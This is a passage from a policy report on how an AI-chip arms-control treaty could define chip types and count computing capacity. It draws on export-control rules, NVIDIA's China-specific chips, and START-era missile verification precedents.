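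The most detailed proposal along these lines is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation. The draft agreement would restrict the training of AI models worldwide. It defines AI chips loosely, as circuits designed mainly for AI, plus other hardware that people could adapt for it, and an annex would give a more precise definition. Scher and colleagues see no "bright line" between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they rely on capacity.

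The draft's unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100 SXM, which it puts at 989 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, or a TPP of 15,824 (slightly below the 15,832 calculated above because of rounding). The draft prohibits clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A cluster can be a set of chips in the same place, or chips in different places that have fast connections or work together. To make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small clusters, the draft also limits the total accelerator memory of an unmonitored cluster to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 GB.

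The table applies these limits to five chips, using the draft's 989 teraFLOPS for both the H100 and the H200. Each number is the size of the largest unmonitored cluster the limit would allow.

| | By TPP | By 16-bit rate | By memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| B200 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B300 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Rubin | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The memory limit makes a large difference for the H200, which would count as an H100 if chips were compared only on operations per second. Scher and colleagues say that memory and other measures matter less than operations per second. That is reasonable for an agreement mainly about training, but they still include memory.

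The draft offers TPP and the 16-bit rate as alternative definitions of an H100-equivalent. The two agree for the H100, but their columns differ for the B300 and Rubin. A B300 is 2.3 H100-equivalents by its 16-bit rate and 3.4 by TPP, while Rubin is 4.0 by its 16-bit rate and 8.8 by TPP. If a state had 10,000 B300s, one side could follow the text and count 22,750 H100-equivalents, and the other could follow it and count 34,125.

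Misreading the specifications can widen the gap. Tom's Hardware lists the B300 at 5 petaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, more than double the 2.25 that follows from NVIDIA's figures. The site probably included sparsity for the B300 but not for the B200, which it lists at 2.25. At 5 petaFLOPS each, the same 10,000 chips would count as about 50,600 H100-equivalents.

The draft counts operations in yet another way for training runs. It prohibits runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and counts each operation in a short number format in full, instead of weighting it by bit length. At their theoretical peak, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit arithmetic. Four B300s, which are also below the limit for an unmonitored cluster, would need only 214 days in 4-bit arithmetic. Real training runs are slower than the peak, but the draft relies on unmonitored clusters being too slow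 for a prohibited run, and the choice of format removes much of that safety margin.

A capacity total therefore still needs an agreed rating for each chip model, and a list of models with agreed ratings is a list of types. Inspectors could in principle avoid the list by measuring every chip, but they would need access to all the chips and would have to allow for the variation described above. The parties would still need a rule for when a modified chip gets a new rating.

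The objection does make that rule less important. If a new type gets its own rating but no special privileges, the threshold can be low. The parties could drop the distinction between variants and new types, and give a new rating to any chip whose declared values differ by more than 5 per cent. New START's 3 per cent threshold worked for much the same reason. High thresholds would be useful mainly in a treaty that banned particular types or allowed only a fixed number of new ones.

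## Chips redesigned to fit export-control definitions

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first used performance figures to define which AI chips needed a licence for export to China. NVIDIA has since designed several chips to fall just below a published limit. The values below for NVIDIA's China models are commonly reported specifications, not taken from its filings or data sheets, and the comparisons with the limits are this report's calculations.

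### October 2022: two conditions joined by "and"

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence only for chips that both scored at least 4,800 for arithmetic performance, on much the same scale as TPP, and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. A chip reached the 4,800 threshold with 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits or 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. The data rate included both directions and every connection except those to memory.

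NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and 600 GB/s on its NVLink connections alone. In November 2022 the company introduced the A800 for China. The A800 had the same arithmetic speed as the A100 but only 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. The H800, which followed in 2023, had the H100's peak 16-bit rate, and so a score of 15,832, but 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth instead of 900. Adding the standard connection to the host computer gives totals of about 464 GB/s for the A800 and 528 GB/s for the H800, both below the limit.

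A maker could escape the rule by lowering either value, so it could choose whichever cut reduced the chip's performance less. For the A100, a 4 per cent cut in arithmetic speed would have been enough. The H100 would have needed a 70 per cent cut, so slowing its link was much the better choice.

Slower links make it harder to train a model on many chips, but the H800 was still very useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

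### October 2023: density replaces the link

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that chips outside it could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It removed link speed from the thresholds, so a slower link no longer kept a chip outside the rule. (In one reply in the same document, the bureau writes that it "retains this parameter", but the new thresholds don't contain it.) It also adopted TPP, because companies had complained that the old rule did not define an "operation".

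If the rule had limited only TPP, buyers could also have avoided it by buying more, smaller chips. For example, three chips with a TPP of 2,300 each together exceed the 4,800 that would put a single chip in the strictest category. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is 7.7 for a chip with that TPP and a die of 300 mm². To get below a density limit, a maker has to use more silicon for the same amount of arithmetic, which makes the workaround expensive.

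| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 4,800 or more | any |
| Strictest | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Second | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Second | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Exporters of chips in the second category could notify the bureau and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a licence. The rule exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres.

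The A800 and H800 were now both in the strictest category. In November 2023 SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA had three new data-centre chips for China, each just below a different limit. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368, 1.3 per cent below the limit of 2,400. The L20 had a density of about 3.14, 2 per cent below 3.2, and the L2 had a TPP of 1,544, 3.5 per cent below 1,600.

The H20 used the same large die as the H100 but had only 15 per cent of its TPP, so its density was 2.9. On a die of 700 mm², its density would have been 3.4, which would have put it in the second category. The density rule did make the design less efficient, since the H20 used 6.7 times as much silicon per unit of TPP as the H100.

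The H20 was meant to be a weak substitute for the H100, but the rule did not limit memory or the links between chips, and the H20 was at least as good in both. It had 96 GB of memory instead of 80, 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth instead of 3.35, and the same 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. It could read 70 GB of model weights in 17.5 milliseconds instead of 21, so it could generate text faster than the H100 when memory was the bottleneck.

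NVIDIA used the exemption for other chips too. Its RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,285, too high to qualify. In December 2023 the company introduced the RTX 4090D for China, with a TPP about 11 per cent lower, at about 4,700. Its performance density was about 7.7, high enough for the strictest category if NVIDIA had marketed it for data centres. An inspector can measure a chip's speed and area but can't tell from the chip how its maker markets it.

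### April 2025: memory and links

The government restricted the H20 by writing to NVIDIA, without first publishing a new rule. According to a company filing, officials told NVIDIA on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. NVIDIA reported that the government was concerned the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for the MI308, its chip for China, and expected charges of up to $800 million.

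The limits reported with this requirement were 1,400 GB/s for memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s for input and output, and 1,700 GB/s for the sum of the two. The H20 met the input and output limit, at about 1,028 GB/s, but its memory bandwidth was almost three times the limit. The limit on the sum stops designers from reaching both of the other limits at once. A chip with 1,390 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 1,090 GB/s of input and output would satisfy each separately, but its total of 2,480 GB/s would be far above 1,700 GB/s.

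NVIDIA's next products for China also fit these limits closely. The RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card released in August 2025, had a memory bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s, down from 1,792 GB/s in the first version. Its arithmetic speed did not change, so its TPP stayed at about 4,750, just below the older limit of 4,800. Reuters reported that another card, the RTX Pro 6000D, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, 2 GB/s below the bandwidth limit. It reportedly had 84 GB of memory, slightly more than an H100, and the reported criteria did not restrict memory capacity.

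### January 2026: a line above existing products

The next rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), made exports easier. BIS would review licence applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. To qualify, a chip had to have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Exporting these chips still required a licence, but makers had a better chance of getting one.

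The rule named NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, is about 25 per cent below both limits. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's article, gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, which are 1 and 8 per cent below the limits. Both chips were already on the market, so the bureau probably chose the limits to fit them.

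The rule also made it pointless to design a chip only for China, because exports of a model to China and Macau could not exceed half of the amount shipped to American customers since the model's launch. For example, a hypothetical single-die version of the B200 would have a TPP of 18,000 and memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, which would satisfy both limits. But if it were made only for China, it would have no export allowance because none would have been shipped to American customers.

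The same cap allows large exports of an older chip that has sold well in the United States. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the research institute IAPS, argues that exports at half the level of American sales would still greatly improve China's capabilities. The rule's summary also requires a chip to have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, but the operative paragraphs do not repeat this condition.

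Applicants had to declare each chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, and explain any change in the model's specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory then had to test a sample from every shipment and confirm that the chips did not exceed any declared value except peak power, which was not tested. This resembles a treaty's baseline declaration and inspection, although the exporter declared the values to its own government.

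The definition of memory bandwidth may leave a gap. A maker must count all traffic between the processor and memory as either memory bandwidth or link bandwidth, but the rule limits only memory bandwidth. In theory, a designer could place some memory behind a fast link so that its traffic counts as link bandwidth. No product is known to have done this.

NVIDIA reported selling Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H100's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November it said it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that the company gave no reason and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

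### From the chip to the data centre

Chinese companies could use restricted chips without importing them by renting time on chips in other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this practice. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In its summary, BIS mentions no change to the performance limits for individual chips, but says the rule removes some of the ways foundries and packaging companies could rebut the presumption that a chip is restricted.

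The rule's new threshold applies to a data centre, or to several linked ones that share work. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that covered chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or certain other countries. That equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to an estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

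When capacity is added up across chips, dividing the same computing power among smaller chips gains nothing, but the measure again omits memory. A customer could use either 757 H200s or 222 B300s without exceeding 12 million TPP, and the H200s would have about twice as much total memory bandwidth.

The table shows what each product for China kept high. I/O stands for input and output.

| Limits | Product | Values under those limits | What stayed high |
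|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: arithmetic score of 4,800 and I/O of 600 GB/s | A800 | 4,992 and about 464 GB/s | Arithmetic, which no longer counted once I/O was low |
| October 2022 | H800 | 15,832 and about 528 GB/s | Arithmetic |
| October 2023: TPP and density | H20 | 2,368 and 2.9 | Memory bandwidth (4,000 GB/s) and NVLink (900 GB/s) |
| October 2023: exemption below a TPP of 4,800 | RTX 4090D | About 4,700 | Density (7.7), which the exemption ignored |
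| April 2025, as reported: memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s | RTX 5090D V2 | 1,344 GB/s | Arithmetic (TPP about 4,750) |
| April 2025, as reported | RTX Pro 6000D | 1,398 GB/s | Memory capacity (84 GB, as reported) |
| January 2026: TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s | No redesign known; H200 eligible | 15,832 and 4,800 GB/s | Memory capacity (141 GB) and NVLink (900 GB/s) |

### Compliance or circumvention?

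NVIDIA has maintained that a chip below the published limit is lawful. In November 2022 it told Reuters that the A800 met the government's clear test for reduced export control and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. Programmability mattered because the rule also covered chips that users could program to reach 600 GB/s.

NVIDIA had a good legal case. BIS told a commenter in 2023 that companies' compliance programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written", and it responded to the A800 and H800 by changing the rule rather than penalising NVIDIA for selling them. Companies also need a published limit so that they know what they may sell before they spend money designing it.

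Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, made a broader argument for selling to China in April 2026, saying that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That is a reason to permit sales, but it doesn't show that a redesigned chip is less dangerous than the original.

The bureau judged the redesigned chips by what buyers could do with them. The controls were meant to limit China's military use of AI, and a chip that trained models nearly as well as a restricted one defeated that purpose. The bureau said it had added performance density to the controls "to prevent technical workarounds". In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit and it still enabled AI work in China, she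 would control it the next day.

NVIDIA and the government disagreed because NVIDIA treated a threshold as the boundary between permitted and restricted chips, while the government treated it as an approximate measure of danger that it could correct. The charge of circumvention is most convincing for the H800, which kept all the arithmetic speed that mattered for AI training and lost only some of the speed of its links to other chips.

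The charge is weaker for the H20. The 2023 rule mainly targeted training, and the H20 had 85 per cent less TPP than the H100. It was strong at running models, which the rule's thresholds did not address. The government later restricted the H20 because of its bandwidth, but nine months after that it opened the way for exports of the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP and 20 per cent more memory bandwidth. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the January rule by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", but the H200 was already on sale when the government restricted the H20.

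### What would be different under a treaty

BIS could correct its definitions because it needed no agreement from China or NVIDIA. Between October 2022 and November 2026, the US government changed its controls on advanced chips at least six times, including in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS also issued important changes as interim final rules, which can take effect before it has considered public comments. It said a six-month delay to the first rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

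Even at that speed, the US government was often late, taking a year to restrict the A800 and about 17 months to restrict the H20. Under a treaty, adding a parameter to the definition would require the consent of the state that benefited from its absence. If China had acquired H800s under a treaty with the 2022 definition, the United States would have had to persuade China to count them differently.

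A government can also reinterpret its own rules more freely than a treaty. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the October 2023 rule did not expressly forbid using chips in third countries to provide computing power to Chinese companies. BIS now maintains that the rule forbade this all along. Companies can complain about such a reading or challenge it in court, but they have to take it seriously in the meantime, whereas a treaty partner could reject it.

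Export controls and treaties also create different incentives. An exporter always wants its chip to fall below the control threshold, so the regulator knows which values the exporter will try to reduce. Under a treaty, a party's preference for calling a system a new type or a variant can change, as Moscow's did between the SS-25 and the RS-24.

Export controls also benefit from chipmakers' advertising. BIS takes its figures from the companies' documents, and a company that wants customers has a reason not to understate the figures. A state that makes accelerators only for its own data centres doesn't have that reason, and could publish a low figure or none at all.

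## How a type definition can be gamed, and which rules counter it

How a state will cheat on a type definition depends on the consequences the treaty attaches to a type. Moscow wanted the SS-25 missile to count as old and the RS-24 to count as new, and the owner of a modified chip could likewise want it to count as either.

Suppose a treaty rates every chip of one type at a TPP of 10,000, and a modified version reaches 11,500. Under a cap on total computing capacity, the owner would want the modified chip to keep the old rating, which hides 1,500 TPP per chip. But if the treaty instead allows 50,000 units of each type, the same owner would want the modified chip to count as a new type, because that would allow another 50,000 units. Negotiators therefore can't choose good thresholds until they know whether owners gain or lose when a chip counts as a new type.

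The examples below are hypothetical unless they name a real product or weapon. They use the earlier illustrative test, which treats a chip as the same product if it differs by up to 5 per cent, a variant if it differs by more than 5 but less than 20 per cent, and a new type if it differs by 20 per cent or more.

### Inflating the baseline

Where a treaty caps new types, a state that expects a faster chip next year can overstate the speed of this year's. If it declares a TPP of 12,000 for a chip that really has 10,000, a successor with 14,000 counts as a variant because it is only 17 per cent above the declared value, even though it is 40 per cent above the real one.

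A cap on total capacity discourages a state from overstating a chip's performance, because the state uses up 12,000 TPP of its allowance for every 10,000 TPP it has. But the cap is a weak deterrent if the state makes the declaration early, when it has few chips. With 100 chips, it overstates its holdings by only 200,000 TPP, and it still has the inflated baseline when it buys 50,000 of the successor chip.

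To keep an owner from overstating a chip's baseline to leave room for later growth, the rules can freeze the baseline at values measured in early production. START I did something similar with launch weight, which the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* describes as the maximum demonstrated in flight tests, so an owner couldn't declare a heavier missile than it had flown. For chips, inspectors could test 100 of the first 5,000 units and use the average as the baseline.

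Under this rule, an honest state might have to declare a variant even though its hardware had not changed, because better software or settings could raise a chip's measured speed by more than 5 per cent after the freeze. The treaty could allow one correction in the first year, but a cheating state could use it too.

### Splitting one design into many products

Suppose inspectors visit a type's sites only if the type has more than 10,000 units. A state with 36,000 chips built on one die design could divide them into four products of 9,000 each, and the inspectors would see none of them. The products would count as separate types under the illustrative test if they had, say, 80, 100, 125 and 160 GB of memory.

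Paired criteria would stop this by giving a product separate treatment only if a measured parameter differed by at least 20 per cent *and* the compute die had a different design. The four products could keep separate memory ratings, but inspectors would count them as one group of 36,000 when deciding where to inspect.

Paired criteria would disadvantage some products that were not designed to game the definition. According to the Institute for Progress, an American policy research organisation, the H100 and H200 each contain one GH100 die, but the H200 has six memory stacks instead of five. Operators have good reasons to buy both, but the two would share an allowance.

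The parties would also have to decide when two designs are the same, a problem START I's negotiators faced too. The treaty did not count bombers built only for use at sea, unless they were modifications of a heavy bomber that it did count. A modification meant a design "essentially identical" to the original. Moscow listed its Tu-142 patrol aircraft as a separate type from the Tu-95 bomber, but the US government described the designs as essentially identical in its analysis, published by the Federation of American Scientists. The negotiators settled the status of the Tu-142 and a few other aircraft by name. A chip treaty could also settle awkward cases by name if there were only a few.

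Pairing criteria works here because it makes a benefit harder to get. But if a restriction applies only to chips that meet both criteria, a manufacturer can avoid it by designing a chip that fails one. The H800 escaped the October 2022 export rule this way, without losing arithmetic speed.

### Merging unlike products under one name

A state can also put different products into one type and declare the weakest product's specifications for all of them. Suppose it has 10,000 chips with the same name, half with 100 GB of memory and half with 118 GB. If it declares 100 GB for each, it reports 1,000,000 GB but has 1,090,000 GB. The undeclared 90,000 GB equals the memory of 900 more chips at 100 GB each.

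Compulsory variants counter this by requiring a separate entry, with its own values, for any product that differs from its type by more than 5 per cent. For an honest state, the extra work is mostly paperwork and demonstrations. START I excused the older American B-52s, models C to F, from its demonstrations, called exhibitions, because they were in long-term storage in Arizona and generally not in a safe condition for inspection. Inspectors could still count them and view them as they stood. Old accelerators in a storeroom could get similar treatment.

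Merging variants into one type does little harm if both sides know about it. Some Soviet SS-11 missiles carried three reentry vehicles that could not be aimed separately, yet START I counted every SS-11 as carrying one warhead. The parties wrote this exception down and banned tests of the missile with more than three reentry vehicles, so the undercount had a known limit.

### Adding silicon to lower performance density

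Enlarging a chip's die to lower its performance density matters only if a treaty copies the American measure. Under the 2023 export rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 and a 600 mm² die has a density of 6.7 and falls in the strictest category. Enlarging the die to 700 mm² lowers the density to 5.7, below that category's limit of 5.92, without slowing the chip.

In November 2023, a Commerce Department official clarified that the whole area of a modern logic die counts when calculating density, including *caches*, the small, fast memories beside the arithmetic circuits, according to CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University. A larger cache can therefore lower a chip's density while making the chip faster in practice.

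A treaty could count only the area of the arithmetic circuits, but inspectors would then need the die layout, which designers guard closely. It is easier to pair the density limit with a limit on total speed, which extra silicon does not change. The American rule does this with a TPP threshold of 4,800, applied to the combined total for everything on a circuit board. This also affects honest makers who put several modest chips on one board. Four chips with a TPP of 1,300 each are individually below every threshold for data-centre chips, but their combined TPP of 5,200 is above the 4,800 threshold.

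Limits on speed and density also leave designers considerable freedom. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched for the best designs for language models that American limits would permit. Their optimised designs were 4 per cent faster at processing a prompt and 27 per cent faster at generating text than a restricted baseline device. They also found that adding limits on a chip's internal architecture made its real performance much more predictable than theoretical speed alone did, with a range of outcomes up to 42.4 times narrower. This is a strong argument for adding parameters to the definition, but an honest state would have to declare another value, and disclose another secret, for each one.

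### Capability that is present but switched off

CSET notes that a bare die can have a higher TPP than the finished product because of binning. The lost performance matters to a treaty only if it can be restored. In that case, declaring 20,000 chips at 10,000 TPP when they are capable of 12,500 leaves 50 million TPP undeclared, equivalent to 5,000 more chips at the declared rating.

Missiles raised the same question, because a test alone may not reveal what a weapon can do. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), American analysts believed that the Soviets had tested the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile, with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. With fuel in place of the ballast, it would have had intercontinental range. The foundation was a conservative critic of the SALT talks, and the claim was an inference from intercepted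 signals.

START I was fairly lenient about unused capability in bombers. Moscow wanted "not equipped" for a weapon to mean that the aircraft *could not* be equipped for it, but the parties rejected this reading. The phrase therefore described only the aircraft's present state, which visible features had to confirm. A chip treaty would probably need to be stricter, because changing a chip's settings may leave no visible sign.

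The strictest counter-rule rates a disputed chip at the highest value in its family unless the owner proves that the reduction is permanent. The H100 PCIe, which has fewer working blocks than the SXM5, would be rated at a TPP of 15,832 instead of 12,800. Each chip would then count for 24 per cent more against an honest owner's allowance, possibly because of circuits that were faulty from the start. To get the lower rating, the owner would need evidence from the chip's maker about how the blocks were disabled, and the maker might refuse to provide it.

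A softer rule would accept reduced ratings only for chip models that were several years old, when any hidden capacity would matter less. Until a model reached that age, the owner of a chip with faulty blocks would have to accept the full rating. START I set a similar age rule for bombers because Soviet negotiators feared that the United States would declare advanced bombers such as the B-2 non-nuclear to keep them out of the main limits. The treaty allowed conversion to a non-nuclear role only for bombers of types first based more than ten years earlier.

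### Samples that never become products

If prototypes don't count, their owner has a reason to keep classifying a product as a prototype. A similar dispute arose over submarines in the 1970s. The Heritage Foundation reported that the Soviet Union had 64 modern missile submarines, two more than the 1972 Interim Agreement allowed. The Carter administration replied that this was not a violation because the additional boats had not undergone sea trials. Similarly, a state could call 8,000 accelerators "evaluation samples" while using them to train models. At a TPP of 40,000 each, they would have the same total TPP as 32,000 counted chips rated at 10,000 each.

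START I's cap of 20 prototype missiles would be too small for chips, since 20 accelerators would fill less than a third of a 72-chip rack. Capping prototypes at a percentage of the state's stock is risky because prototypes may be much faster than its other chips. For a state with 500,000 chips, a 2 per cent cap would allow 10,000 prototypes, and if these were four times as fast as the rest, they would add 8 per cent to its capacity. A better cap would limit the combined TPP of all prototypes, which would also stop a state from running five "prototype" models at once.

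START I limited how many prototypes could fly and barred them from submarine bases and the maintenance facilities of ICBM bases. A chip treaty could likewise confine prototype chips to declared test sites, and it could also set a time limit, such as one year.

These rules would hurt honest engineers more than the other counter-rules would. Some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together under a customer's real load, and a low cap would delay finding them. If repairs took longer than a year, the state would also have to start counting chips that didn't yet work properly.

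### When nobody is cheating

Every counter-rule above produces more declarations, and chipmakers change their products far more often than missile designers do. A rough count of commonly reported launches shows NVIDIA releasing at least 20 products with matrix-arithmetic circuits in 2025:

| Market | Products | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | B300, RTX Pro 6000 Server Edition, RTX Pro 6000D | 3 |
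| Desktop workstations | RTX Pro 6000 (two editions), 5000, 4500, 4000 (two sizes), 2000 | 7 |
| Desktop gaming | RTX 5090, 5090D, 5090D V2, 5080, 5070 Ti, 5070, 5060 Ti (two memory sizes), 5060, 5050 | 10 |

The count leaves out laptop chips, small modules and different boards with the same package. A treaty that covered only data-centre products would have required three declarations from this list, compared with 20 for one that covered anything usable for AI. The treaty's scope therefore affects the workload at least as much as its thresholds do.

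Steppings and data-sheet corrections add to the notices required for new products. If ten suppliers each release 20 products a year, and each product has one stepping and one correction, the parties exchange 600 notices a year, or more than two per working day. A deliberate misstatement would be easier to miss among so many honest notices.

False accusations would also add up. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 batches of chips in a year, two of which break the rules. If the test detects 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest batches, inspectors will make about two correct accusations and ten false ones. Requiring a second sample from each flagged batch to fail as well would reduce the false accusations to about one every ten years and still catch 81 per cent of the violations. This works only if the two samples don't share a source of error, such as an overheated building.

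START I offers a precedent for reducing paperwork. Turning a missile into a museum exhibit could change five parts of the treaty's data base, but an agreed statement required only one notification per event. Similarly, one notice could cover a chip repackaging that changed memory, bandwidth and power together. Steppings that left every measured value within 5 per cent could go into a quarterly list, without a demonstration. A state could hide an important revision in that list, so inspectors would need the right to test a few entries.

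### Precise thresholds or a general clause

A treaty could forbid circumvention in general instead of trying to anticipate every move. SALT II contained such a clause alongside its five per cent rule, but the United States based its charges about the SS-25 on the specific rules about types and reentry vehicles.

A dispute over the earlier Interim Agreement shows how both approaches can fail. The agreement barred converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the parties never agreed on what "heavy" meant. They agreed not to enlarge silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent, but didn't make clear whether this limit applied to one dimension or both. Making a silo 15 per cent deeper increases its volume by 15 per cent, but making it 15 per cent wider as well brings the increase to 52 per cent.

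The United States tried to fill the gap with a unilateral statement that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light ICBM as heavy. The Soviet Union openly declined to accept this definition, and then replaced the SS-11, with a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, at about 100. American intelligence did not find that the silos had grown beyond the limit, and the State Department later conceded that the missile's size was not a violation. The Heritage Foundation concluded that the new missiles had offended the spirit of the agreement "but not its letter". That is a fair complaint about Soviet conduct, although the "spirit" it refers to was the American definition.

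The best argument for precise rules is that people will have to apply them repeatedly. The American legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that detailed rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they are worth the effort when the same question arises often. It would arise often under a chip treaty, because there are hundreds of chip changes a year. A vague clause also exposes lawful conduct to suspicion. During the START I talks, American negotiators had to assure Moscow that British tests of American-made Trident missiles were not a way around the treaty. They could settle one such question in advance, but a chip treaty might raise dozens.

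The argument for a general clause is that a cheat can learn from precise rules exactly how far it can go. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Handler Chayes warned that precision creates loopholes, which then require a procedure for continual revision and interpretation. John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, went further in *Rules and Principles* (2002), arguing that broad principles can provide more certainty than detailed rules when the subject is complex, changes quickly and involves large economic interests. AI chips fit that description well.

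Precise thresholds are better than general standards for deciding how a chip counts. Two rival states would each interpret "circumvention" to suit themselves, and no authority above them can enforce the rules. General standards can make companies cautious because a government can investigate and punish them. American exporters, for example, are liable if they "have knowledge" of a violation, and CSET found that firms often go well beyond the text of the regulations to protect themselves.

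A general clause would still be useful for deciding what the parties must discuss. The 2023 export rule worked partly in this way. Exporters had to notify the government before exporting chips in what Mondaq, a legal news service, called a "gray zone". These chips were below the main threshold but might still "contravene the original intention of the rule". Similarly, either side in START I could ask the consultative commission whether a new weapon was a new *kind* of strategic arm, even if its owner had not announced it as one, but asking did not change anyone's obligations.

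Applied to chips, such a clause would let a state question a product that met every threshold but seemed designed to evade them. The product would keep its declared rating during the questioning. An honest state would have to spend time answering and might have to reveal technical details. A limit of, say, ten questions a year would keep a rival from using the clause to collect trade secrets.

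## Declaring, checking and disputing a type

Under New START, a missile's owner gave notice of it, supplied data on it and exhibited it before the other side treated it as an established type. Inspectors then compared other missiles with the one they had seen.

### From first notice to settled status

Under New START, the first notice was due when the first prototype arrived at a declared facility, such as a test range. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the notice had to help the other side tell the prototype from existing types. START I had required notice earlier, before the first prototype left the factory. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications* explains that this gave the other side time to prepare to watch the prototype leave.

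The second notice was due after the twentieth test flight or 30 days before deployment, though the owner could send it sooner. The missile then became a new type, and the owner declared its number of stages, weight, length, diameter and launch canister. An owner that abandoned the missile had to report that too, and any remaining prototypes stayed under the treaty until the owner destroyed them.

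The owner then held an exhibition at a time and place of its choosing. For a missile kept in a canister, as Russian ICBMs were, the owner had to display the assembled missile, a first stage and the canister. Inspectors could measure all three. They could not use cameras, but the owner's staff took photographs at their request. Both sides signed a report of the measurements, in which the inspectors could note anything ambiguous. For new variants of missiles, START I had required the exhibition to take place between 15 and 30 days after the notice.

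In later inspections, inspectors measured a missile at the same points as at the exhibition and accepted it if the results were within 3 per cent of the declared values. Each missile also had a unique identifier, which its owner applied and could never change. If a canister hid the identifier, the owner had to repeat it on the outside. Vaddi (2019) points out in *Bringing Russia's New Nuclear Weapons Into New START* that American inspectors could use these identifiers to follow each weapon from production to destruction.

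Questions that an inspection left open could go to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which normally met at least twice a year and had to meet whenever either side asked. Its work was confidential. It had a delegation from each side and no arbiter, so it could settle a question only if both sides agreed.

### Avangard under its cover

Russia's Avangard is a glider that can carry a nuclear weapon and manoeuvre in the atmosphere. Russia put it on the SS-19, a missile already covered by New START. Vaddi wrote in August 2019 that a US official had called Avangard an existing type. On this view, the system was an SS-19 with an unusual payload, which could not make the missile new because the treaty measured missiles without their front sections.

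Russia nevertheless showed Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019, saying that it wanted to maintain the viability of the treaty. The treaty required an exhibition for every new variant but not for an ordinary SS-19, so Russia had probably declared the missile or its silo a variant of the SS-19. The declaration is not public, so this is an inference. Russia's stated reason also resembles the wording of Article VIII, which required a party to act if its own conduct might create an ambiguous situation.

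The exhibition could confirm the missile's type, but probably not how many warheads were on it. An owner could cover the reentry vehicles as long as inspectors could still count them, and the negotiators had assumed that each would be a cone of a certain size. If Russia covered the glider, as seems likely, the inspectors saw one large shape that could also have been a shroud over several ordinary warheads. They could use radiation detectors only to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. The problem would not have arisen under START I, which counted every SS-19 as carrying six warheads, whatever was on it. Three months before the exhibition, Vaddi had recommended that the commission negotiate how Russia should present the weapon to inspectors.

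Handling can also change the measurement that identifies an item. In Russia's START I data, the first stage of the SS-25 was 8.10 m long, but a footnote gave 6.5 m, or 20 per cent less, for a stage burned without its nozzle. Without the footnote, an inspector who measured the remains could have concluded that they came from a different missile. Chip declarations would need similar footnotes, since a package is thinner without its metal lid.

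### A form for one chip

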